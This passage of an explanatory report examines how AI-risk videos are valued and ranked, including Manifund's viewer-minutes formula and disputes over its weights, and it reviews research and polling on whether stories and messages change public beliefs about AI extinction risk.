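Shares like these can change within days. Jacob Coxon's written post alone drew nearly four times as many views as the study's estimated total for existential risk, and a sample of videos would miss it. Seven months earlier, Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic with a post warning that "the world is in peril", which drew only about 1 million views in 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026). Views of posts and videos are not equivalent, however, because reading a post takes much less time than watching a film.

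Readers of the study raised two objections. The first was that people can view a video without agreeing with it. A video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" counts the same as one that people loved, and platforms show AI videos to people who watch in irritation or scroll past. The second was that AI makes videos cheaper to produce, so the 3-to-1 ratio might reflect what creators find worth posting more than what the public thinks. Free Systems had itself called sentiment "a crude object" and preferred to describe the two sides as adopters and resisters.

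The other reader doubted that memes belong on the positive side, since someone can use AI to make a panda dance without having a favourable view of AI. Memes and effects are the largest topic in the study. Without them, adopting content's lead shrinks to about 1.7 to 1, and existential risk rises to about 3% of what is left.

The choice of keywords could introduce a larger error, and nobody knows its size or direction. A longer list of positive terms would find more positive videos. A search for positive or negative words may also miss a calm explainer about how researchers test AI models, and the strict second check probably removed some videos that present both sides. The 2% is therefore a rough estimate for videos that are clearly positive or negative about AI.

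A small share of views may still matter if the viewers include people who influence policy. Free Systems notes that elites debate many of the most important policies long before the wider public hears about them.

### A formula for the value of a video

Marcus Abramovitch, who helps allocate grants for the funding platform Manifund, and Manifund's Austin Chen tried to take the audience into account in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, published in September 2025. They wanted to give donors a common measure for AI safety work, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. Their formula is:

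Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Abramovitch used creators' own data where they shared it. Otherwise, he took views and lengths from YouTube and assumed people watched 33% of each video. He then divided the result by the cost, counting unpaid work at the salary the creator could have earned and subtracting any income from advertising and sponsors.

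The other three terms are weights that Abramovitch chose after watching many of the videos and talking to people in the field. Audience quality is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population. It is higher if viewers are influential, wealthy, very intelligent or about to choose a career, and could be as high as a billion for a video watched only by the president of the United States. Abramovitch gave every channel at least 2, since people who watch online videos have internet access and free time. He gave Robert Miles 12 because his viewers are technical and some had gone on to work in AI safety. To show that such numbers were reasonable, he noted that economic output per person in the United States is about seven times the world average.

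Chen wanted to include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose fans include heads of state. Chen's co-author, Abramovitch, left Patel out because very few of his episodes counted as AI safety.

Fidelity combines how important a message is with how well the audience receives it. The average Robert Miles video scores 1. Another video scores 0.1 if a donor values ten minutes of it as much as one minute of Miles. Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who most wants people to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development, and −1 to one that calls for the fastest possible development.

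The formula measures how useful a video is to a particular campaign, not how well it informs the public. None of the weights directly measures accuracy, so an exaggerated video could score well on fidelity if its audience took in exactly what the maker intended. A funder of pro-industry influencers could use the same formula with the alignment scores reversed.

Abramovitch estimated that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, and compared this with other ways to buy attention. Paying people the global average income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting a video on YouTube would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 if the figure is tripled for its mainly American audience. The comparison is uneven because the channels' figure includes all the quality weights and the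 first two alternatives include none. But the figures for the alternatives leave out the cost of producing the video or advertisement.

### The *AI 2027* film as an example

Enough data is public to follow the calculation for the *AI 2027* film. By December 2025, people had watched it for 1.4 million hours, or 84 million minutes. This total already accounts for views, length and share watched. At a total cost of about $160,000, that comes to 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, or about $0.11 per hour. Abramovitch used a lower cost of $126,000 because Aric Floyd had given him a smaller figure for staff time. That gives 667 viewer-minutes per dollar, about a quarter more.

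The quality weights make far more difference. Abramovitch gave Miles's channel an overall weight of 12 and gave 0.1 to the TikTok account of Michaël Trazzi, who mostly posts clips from interviews about AI. The film would score 6,300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar with Miles's weight and about 53 with the TikTok weight.

80,000 Hours instead compares an hour of watching with an hour of reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be in the charity's target audience and are probably less engaged, but they are also less likely to have found the charity some other way. Messinger thought that reasonable estimates for the value of a video hour ranged from 1/3 to 1/300 of a reading hour. On those estimates, the film cost about $0.34 to $34 for the equivalent of a reading hour. She wrote that even the highest cost is at the lower end of the range for other programmes that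 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile.

For the "MechaHitler" film, the same calculation gives about $1.25 to $125. This hundredfold uncertainty matters most if 80,000 Hours is choosing between videos and articles, and less if it is comparing the two films. If the films' audiences are similar, the same discount applies to both, and the first film still costs less than a third as much per hour.

### How the weights change the ranking

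Miles's channel shows how the weights can reverse a ranking. Abramovitch first estimated that it had produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar, compared with 525 for the *AI 2027* film. Miles's weight of 12 raises his score to about 380. If the film got a fidelity score of 0.5, as AI in Context did, and full marks for alignment, the minimum audience weight of 2 would keep it at 525, still ahead of Miles. But a donor who thinks the film's viewers are no more valuable than average would give them a weight of 1, which would lower its score to about 260 and put Miles ahead.

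In the comments on *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, Trazzi objected to the low weights given to his work. Abramovitch had given Trazzi's YouTube channel, The Inside View, a weight of 0.2. Trazzi argued that his content was worth more than a sixtieth of Miles's, since the channel's second most watched video is an interview with Miles. He proposed 2.7 for the channel and 2 for his TikTok, where 88% of his audience was over 25 and more than half lived in high-income countries.

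Neel Nanda, another commenter, found the fidelity score behind the TikTok figure implausible because he thought most people there scroll without properly engaging with a video. Trazzi replied that 15.5% of viewers had watched his most popular clip to the end, and that about one in twenty of those probably followed him afterwards. But he agreed that his score was too high compared with Abramovitch's scores for other channels, and halved it, which reduced the overall weight to 1. The same clips had received weights of 0.1, 2 and 1 within two days.

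Abramovitch defended his weights by arguing that clips from other people's podcasts don't get a message across well and that short videos have a much less valuable audience. He encouraged people to put their own weights into his spreadsheet. When Nick Laing suggested that 12 was too high for Miles, Abramovitch replied that he had wanted to go higher. Chen wrote that he and Abramovitch were more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of a single quality-adjusted minute. That greater confidence in the rankings is hard to reconcile with disagreements this large, since the weights directly affect the rankings.

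Some of the dispute was about facts. In a comment on Manifund's copy of *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, Trazzi wrote that the figure for his TikTok watch time was ten times too low and that his costs should be $8,000, not $24,000. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch was willing to correct the data but thought the cost should be $26,000, because Trazzi had worked for 13 weeks, partly without pay. At that cost, the corrected score would be about 120.

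Miles also thought the figures were wrong. He had received about $300,000, not $1 million, and estimated that people had watched his videos for 144 million minutes, including most of his videos for Computerphile. These numbers would raise his channel's figure from 32 to nearly 480 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time.

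Michael Dickens ranked the channels without quality weights, using the figures as first published. He calculated views per dollar and a combined score based on views and viewer-minutes. A channel that was average on both would score 1.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
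| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's TikTok account is far ahead on views but only fifth on the combined score. AI in Context and Species do well on both, though the result for AI in Context depends on one hit video. Rational Animations does badly on both because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others together. Doom Debates comes last, but its host, Liron Shapira, argued that much of its value comes from the chance that it will become far more popular, and Dickens agreed.

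The Future of Life Institute podcast ranks high because of an error. Abramovitch credited it with all 17 million views of the institute's channel, but Trazzi found that the podcast had only about 1 million of them. At the assumed cost of $500,000, the podcast got 2 views per dollar instead of 35.

### Whether a minute is the right unit

The formula treats one person watching for an hour as equal to 60 similar people watching for a minute each. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people see a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, even though the longer video produces more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). He thought short videos ranked low because of the choice of measure. Abramovitch was unsure about Kaufman's example, but would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. He asked whether anyone had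 ever acted because of a video shorter than a minute.

Drew Spartz of Species suggested using advertising prices to measure a creator's influence. He earned roughly $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, a difference he attributed to the number of advertisements YouTube shows. The longer video earned less than twice as much per view, despite being four times as long. He also estimated that short-form views are worth 10 to 100 times less to advertisers than views of longer videos. But people watch short clips for much less time, so these prices alone don't show how much a minute of viewing is worth.

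Short clips may also have an effect that watch time doesn't measure. Matt Brooks argued that after someone watches one, the platform shows them more videos on the subject. He would choose 20 million views of 25 seconds on Trazzi's account over 500,000 views of 30 minutes on *The Cognitive Revolution*, though the clips produce only about half as many viewer-minutes. He thought many of the podcast's viewers were already convinced.

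### Watching, learning and acting

One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity distributes rather than the malaria cases it prevents. Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, similarly argued that YouTube measures exposure but offers no data on whether viewers understood a video, updated their beliefs or changed their behaviour. Percy has a stake in the interactive format he recommends as an alternative, but the makers of AI in Context admit the same gap.

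Abramovitch largely accepts this. He wrote that donors really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and that watch time is an imperfect proxy for engagement. He planned to give more weight to articles and books in later estimates because reading takes more effort.

Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argued that donors who want viewers to act should count the actions a video leads to. His main example is a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations that shows how to email a politician about AI risk in 17 seconds, using a tool from ControlAI. The video had no more than 80,000 views and led to over 2,000 emails, or at least 2.5 for every 100 views. Rational Animations' video with ControlAI had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believed from talking to both organisations that it had led to many fewer emails. He thought Siliconversations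 did better because the whole video was about sending the email.

People who choose to watch a video about emailing politicians may be more willing than most to send an email, and Trazzi gave no exact count for the animated video. Still, the animated video would almost certainly rank higher on viewer-minutes and lower on emails, so a donor needs to know which measure matters before using either ranking.

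Trazzi proposed replacing viewer-minutes with views multiplied by successful calls to action per view, while keeping the three quality weights. Views cancel out, which leaves a weighted count of actions. He also added weights for originality and for whether a video fills a gap. For example, he thought that someone who had seen five videos about *AI 2027* would change their mind more after watching *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd with its own story, than after watching the average one of those five.

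It makes sense to value originality, but donors have to choose a number for each new weight, and the existing three can already change a score more than a hundredfold. Trazzi also recognised that counting actions could be short-sighted, because a video may be only the first step in a career change that takes years.

### A plan to test the measure on viewers

Abramovitch wrote that his estimates should not cause large shifts in funding, but Mox used viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a planned fellowship for creators. A third-year economics student at Berkeley applied on Manifund for $14,800 to study the value of such minutes by comparing YouTube's engagement figures with what viewers understood and how far they wanted to learn more. The study would include eight watch parties of ten people each. Three raters would score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos for accuracy and depth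 of reflection, and four experts would review the scoring rules. The original formula had no accuracy score, which the study would have added.

The watch parties alone would have cost $11,000 for 120 hours of viewing, or about $92 per hour. That is roughly 800 times what 80,000 Hours spent per hour watched on YouTube. This difference in cost may help explain why video makers seldom collect this kind of data.

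The student does not appear to have published any results. Any results would have had limits, because 80 people paid $40 an hour to watch videos in a group in Berkeley are unlike people who come across a video at home. The plan had no comparison group, so the study could have tested how well people understood a video but not whether it changed their minds.

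## Whether videos and stories change what people believe about AI risk

Psychologists and communication researchers have spent decades testing whether stories change beliefs, mostly on subjects such as health and prejudice. Few have tested videos or articles about AI risk, and some of those tests had no comparison group. The older research gives an idea of how large an effect to expect and how long it might last.

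### How stories persuade

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described transportation as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on a story's events. People in this state lose touch with some of what they know about the real world, including facts that contradict the story, and are less inclined to argue with it.

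The psychologists Green and Brock gave students "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The students rated how absorbed they had been and answered questions about the world. In three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 students, the more absorbed half gave answers that fitted the story better, such as that stabbings were more common and the world was less just. The differences were small and often not statistically significant in a single experiment, but they were significant when Green and Brock combined all three. In the second experiment, the students also went back through the story and circled "Pinocchios", meaning anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 on average, and the others between 10 and 11.

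Green and Brock checked whether people who already see the world as violent find a story about murder more absorbing. They had recorded 50 students' beliefs weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a fourth experiment, they varied how absorbed students were in a story about a boy and his dog who are starving on an iceberg but do not harm each other. One group read normally, while another had to search for words too difficult for a ten-year-old, which made the story less absorbing. On a seven-point scale of beliefs about subjects such as loyalty, the normal readers scored 4.86, those searching for words 4.65 and students who had not read the story 4.50. The story therefore changed beliefs, and probably changed them more when readers were absorbed in it. Some of the gap between the two groups of readers may be because those searching for words understood the story less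 well, since the gap became less certain when Green and Brock adjusted for how well the students remembered it.

Students were about equally absorbed and persuaded by the story "Murder at the Mall" whether they read it as a newspaper report or as a short story from a fiction magazine. A viewer who knows that the AI called Sable is invented may therefore still form beliefs about how real AI systems would behave. This is only indirect evidence, because readers already know that murders happen, but nobody has seen an AI take over.

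*Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences* (Dahlstrom, 2014) explains why a story can persuade regardless of its accuracy. A general scientific claim needs evidence, but a story about one particular experience seems to demonstrate the claim without further justification. Because each event in a story causes the next, the ending can seem inevitable even when many others were possible. Audiences also judge a story by whether it seems lifelike, which is partly why facts rarely work as a rebuttal. When a news report contains both statistics and individual cases, the cases shape people's impressions more. Telling viewers that *AI 2027* shows one of many possible paths may therefore do little to weaken the impression it leaves.

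An obvious intention to persuade is one of the few things known to weaken a story's influence, because people resist when they feel manipulated. Sponsors on both sides of the AI debate therefore have reason to prefer creators speaking in their own voice to advertisements, and to avoid drawing attention to the fact that they are paying them.

Dahlstrom and Scheufele (2018) describe storytelling as "agnostic to truth" in *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling*. They think stories can help teach a fact or encourage a behaviour, but can be counterproductive when the goal is to get people to weigh evidence. An audience that has learned to judge claims by the story is no better able to resist the next communicator, who may tell a better story in support of a weaker case. They suggest telling stories about how scientists reach their conclusions, so that viewers follow the reasoning along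 with the character. But they doubt this would be enough on its own, because people who know more about science are not necessarily more willing to accept its findings.

### How large the effects usually are

In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) used several meta-analyses to combine the results of many studies. They found small positive correlations between exposure to a story and beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour that fit it. The result for beliefs came from 37 comparisons with 7,376 people, but the result for behaviour came from only five comparisons.

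*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 people, all using film, television, radio or podcasts. It reports effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.3 SD moves an average person above about 62% of the comparison group. The table converts the 2016 correlations to the same scale, assuming groups of equal size.

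| Outcome | 2016 analysis, correlation | 2016 analysis, approximate SD | 2025 analysis, SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Importance given to an issue | not covered | not covered | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Beliefs about what others do or approve of | not covered | not covered | 0.06 (not significant) |

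The two analyses find fairly similar effects on beliefs, attitudes and intentions. Only four studies measured the effect on how important people consider an issue, so that estimate is much less certain, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly half a standard deviation. This is a serious gap for AI risk, because many people already believe in the risk but rank it low among their concerns.

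*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, reports a smaller overall correlation of 0.063. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones.

Most of these figures come from comparing a story with either an unrelated message or no message at all. Stories have a smaller advantage, and perhaps none, over a plain message with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 such comparisons and could not detect a reliable difference for any outcome. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), which also combined 14 studies, found that stories were better at changing attitudes and intentions but no better at changing beliefs. Another meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics were more closely linked to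 beliefs and attitudes, and stories to intentions.

An estimate of the chance of human extinction is a belief, so a good argument might change it as much as a story would, if people watch to the end. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that they attract a large and varied audience. The makers of AI in Context gave a similar reason for their first film's success. If they are right, they made a good decision by putting a complete argument in the third film, as long as the story still attracted viewers.

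### Surveys before and after a video, article or talk

Alexia Georgiadis ran an early test of AI risk material at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential threats. The test consisted of ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch adults from the paid survey site Prolific. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, then watched one of three videos or read one of seven news articles and answered again. The videos were a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears about AI, a warning from Elon Musk and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*. The increase averaged 4.8 percentage points more for videos than for articles.

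The main weakness is that every participant saw a warning about AI, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed without one. People who give a rough guess about extinction may give a different one ten minutes later, especially if the survey has made them think about it.

For the study's other measure, participants listed events that could cause human extinction, and Georgiadis counted someone as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up. By this measure, awareness rose for 40% of participants on average, and for between 26% and 64% depending on the item. But the measure grouped people who moved AI down the list with those who did not change their answer, so many would still count as more aware if everyone answered at random both times. Vasco Grilo, a reader of Otto's summary, objected to the same treatment of the percentage estimates. For those estimates, the average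 change avoids the problem because increases and decreases can cancel out.

Another reader thought the CNN video had done especially well because of Hawking's reputation. Jakub Kraus pointed out that most of the video was an interview with the filmmaker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mainly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. Kraus thought the video might have done well because of Barrat's smooth delivery. The study had only one example of each combination of speaker and format, so it is not possible to tell from it whether either explanation is right.

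*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how attendees' views changed at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human data. Audience questions followed. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most did not change their answer, while 29 gave a higher estimate and 6 gave a lower one.

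| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject. Newcomers changed their estimates most. They had started with roughly the same estimates as everyone else, so the better-informed people did not change less because they had less room to move. The better-informed people may have already heard Soares's arguments and taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two experts lowered their estimates, too few to show a pattern.

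Attendees also became more confident in their answers, especially newcomers. The paper interprets this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. The added confidence could equally come from hearing an hour of fluent discussion, and it does not make their estimates more accurate.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the overall shift was thousands of times more likely under their best-fitting explanation than if people were equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation does not show what caused the shift. The event had no comparison group, and its speaker and moderator wrote the paper. They acknowledge that attendees who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The poll also recorded answers in broad ranges, so a move from just below 60% to just above it would count as a rise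 of 20 points.

### Experiments with a comparison group

In May 2024, researchers ran a survey experiment with about 3,000 Americans. Some read a news-style article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits of AI for health, jobs, safety and education or its risks in the same areas, and a comparison group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the negative article lowered expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and support for developing it by 0.67. The positive article raised them by 0.40 and 0.24. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one had no clear effect on it.

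Random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence than the surveys at Harvard and the Existential Risk Observatory. It suggests that bad news about AI changes people's views more than good news, although the negative article may have been better argued. That article was also about errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots rather than extinction, and it combined so many complaints that the experiment cannot show which ones mattered. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article but had no similar test for the comparison group, which may therefore have included less attentive people. This could distort the result somewhat.

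An earlier experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested messages only one sentence long. One described AI as social progress, and the other described it as a Pandora's box of dangers and mentioned the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the positive sentence, 55% among those who read the negative one and 58% among those who read neither. The effects found in 2024 were larger, which suggests that a detailed article changes opinions more than a single sentence does, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

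In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the Cornell researchers Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial with a better comparison for video. They planned to assign 1,500 people to one of three short educational videos. One explains how technology can replace human workers, one explains how it can make workers more productive, and the third is about the Coase theorem, an economic idea about bargaining. Because everyone watches an educational video, any differences between the groups should come from the content.

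The trial is about work and inequality, so it cannot show whether videos change beliefs about extinction. But it includes a useful measure of behaviour, which is whether participants opt in to learning new skills. Half of them see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions, which tests whether people apply a general lesson about technology to AI without being prompted. Bottan and Preuss planned to collect the data in the second half of June 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 18 June, lists no results.

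### Video, text and personalised stories

The Existential Risk Observatory's result in favour of video is weak evidence about the effect of format, because its videos and articles had different speakers, lengths and arguments. Three of the seven articles came from Dutch newspapers, and one of those was a call for a more ambitious digital policy in The Hague, which was a milder message than that of any of the videos.

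*The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) reports a fairer comparison, from a foreign policy experiment that used four versions of the material: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text without images and a short text. The researchers preregistered their predictions and methods, and expected the video to produce the strongest emotions and the largest change in policy views. But the video did about as well as the long text without images and slightly worse than the one with images. All three longer versions beat the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

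The detail in a message may therefore matter more than whether people watch or read it. In the *Siri* experiment too, the text made a difference but pictures did not, even when they showed menacing AIs from films. AI safety groups may still have good reason to use video. An AI-generated clip in a survey is a poor substitute for a film with an actor and a professional crew, and people in an experiment read a long text because it is part of the task. On YouTube, a film can reach people who would never open an essay on the same subject.

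Stories can also make a distant danger vivid by putting the audience in them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. The system uses personal details from the participant to write an opening and plan a plot. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes, while the system suggests phrases that they can accept or ignore.

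Ashkinaze and colleagues tested a system for writing personalised stories in two preregistered experiments. In one, with 1,007 people, the stories were about a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor caused by cuts to research funding. In the other, with 894 people, they were about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. One comparison group read an existing story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much more the personalised stories changed people's answers than each comparison did, in standard deviations (SD).

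| Outcome and comparison | Research funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against an existing story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy views, against an existing story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personalised stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but only the satellite story had a large effect on policy views. The researchers think this is because people had firmer opinions about research funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Participants who knew little about research funding did become more supportive, while the others' views hardly changed. This resembles the Harvard result, where newcomers also changed their views most.

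If this explanation is right, AI risk stories may become less persuasive as the subject becomes more familiar. An estimate from early 2023 might overstate the effect on an audience in late 2026 that has seen Coxon's warning and the arguments that followed. But people can know a lot about AI and little about loss of control, so it's unclear which kind of familiarity would matter.

Participants' complaints are also relevant to AI scenarios. Some did not believe the 14-month wait, though others said it made the problem real to them. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such doubts were more common about satellites than about research funding, yet the satellite story changed policy views more. Other participants became so caught up in their own predicament that they thought less about the policy behind it. A story about one family in an AI disaster could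 have the same problem if it does not explain what a government or company could have done differently.

The experiments did not include AI risk. They also tested the system as a whole, so they do not show whether the personal details, the scenario or the act of writing had the largest effect. Absorption seems to have mattered less than Green and Brock's theory would suggest. In an exploratory analysis, most of the system's apparent influence on policy views came from people seeing a connection to their own lives.

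### Why the results may not apply to real viewers

Participants who estimate the chance of extinction, watch PewDiePie warn that everyone is going to die and then see the same question again can easily guess the survey's purpose. Some may give the answer they think the researcher wants, while others may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot distinguish either reaction from a real change of mind.

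Participants may give the answers they think researchers want. A comparison group that reads about the same subject helps control for this, because its members can also guess what the researchers hope to find. Ashkinaze and colleagues used their existing stories partly for this reason. Their results for research funding are also hard to explain as politeness, since participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported both more support for funding and a stronger sense that it affected them. Researchers can also separate the questions from the message in time, as Green and Brock did when they recorded students' beliefs weeks before the story, or measure something that requires effort from participants.

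People who choose to hear about AI risk also differ from those who don't. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that in earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Opinion may have changed since then, but the gap is so large that the talk almost certainly drew an unusual audience. Those who took both surveys may have been unusual even among the attendees, since 40 people answered only before the talk and 24 only after it.

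Paid participants avoid this problem, but they see material they would never have chosen. An experiment might overestimate a film's effect by making people pay attention, or underestimate it by including people who would have clicked away. Evidence from other subjects suggests that overestimates are more common. Rahmani and colleagues found average effects of 0.32 SD in laboratories, 0.28 SD online and 0.11 SD in more natural settings, where the effect was not clearly different from zero. The average view of the *AI 2027* film covered less than a third of it, so its effect per view could be well below what an experiment with attentive viewers would find. Peter Wildeford also warned that users of Prolific, which recruits paid participants, are more liberal and educated than the public, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

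Effects may also fade. The Existential Risk Observatory, Kestin and Soares, Ashkinaze and colleagues, and the 2024 experiment with news articles all measured opinions only right after showing people the material. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. If that applied here, the rise of 6.8 percentage points would shrink to 3.4, but the study did not test this.

The best evidence on whether the effects last comes from studies of stories about other subjects. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 SD immediately and 0.20 SD after more than a day, and some studies found effects months or years later. In almost all the studies that measured the same effect more than once, it declined. The immediate and delayed averages come partly from different studies, so the small gap between them doesn't establish that the effects barely fade.

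Oschatz and Marker give reasons why the effects of stories might fade faster or slower than those of plain arguments. People absorbed in a plot may not examine its claims closely, which could leave them with weaker beliefs, or they may keep thinking about the characters for days, which could strengthen the effect. In the 14 studies they combined, stories still had a larger effect than plain arguments on attitudes and intentions at the later measurement, though both effects may have faded by then.

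This evidence concerns a single exposure or a short series, but people use YouTube and TikTok every day. Research on television suggests that repetition matters. About 70% of American broadcast network shows feature violence, and Dahlstrom reports that heavy viewers come to see the world as more dangerous than it is. People who are already fearful may watch more television, so the programmes may not explain all of the difference. If repetition does shape beliefs about AI, most people's feeds will push them towards something other than fear of extinction, which accounts for only about 2% of the reach of the AI videos that Free Systems studied.

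## Which messages make people care enough to act

A video can convince people that AI is dangerous without changing how they vote or what they ask of their representatives. Most Americans already see a danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and about 8 in 10 said that keeping it under human control should be a priority in the government's approach to AI.

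### Concern, priority and action

These questions let people say they are very concerned about several issues at once, such as AI, the rent and the war with Iran. How important an issue looks depends heavily on the question. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote. But only about 40% of voters named it as the country's most important issue in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About 30% named the state of democracy, which left roughly 30% for all other issues, including AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports another survey before the November midterms that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

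The 73% also includes people with different worries. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to human control of AI, but in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

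In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, safety advocate Rob Wiblin (2026) of 80,000 Hours wrote of the majorities who want more careful AI development, "What's missing is that it isn't yet extremely important to them". He urged readers to tell friends and colleagues about their concerns, post about them and contact their representatives. He expects future AI incidents to make the public care more.

People have firmer opinions about AI data centres. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that 7 in 10 Americans would oppose one near them, including 48% who would strongly oppose it. Few people would know where to object to a loss of control over AI, but a data centre is in a particular place and usually needs permission from local officials, so opponents know what to ask for and whom to ask.

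Even a pressing personal worry may not lead to political action. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

### Seismic's test of 18 messages

The focus groups were part of the research for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. Its main experiment ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. The researchers wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

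This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important, as they can in many polls. A message scores around zero if people choose it as the most persuasive about as often as they choose it as the least persuasive.

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
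| Inequality | More often chosen as least persuasive |
| Mental health | More often chosen as least persuasive, mainly because of one message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

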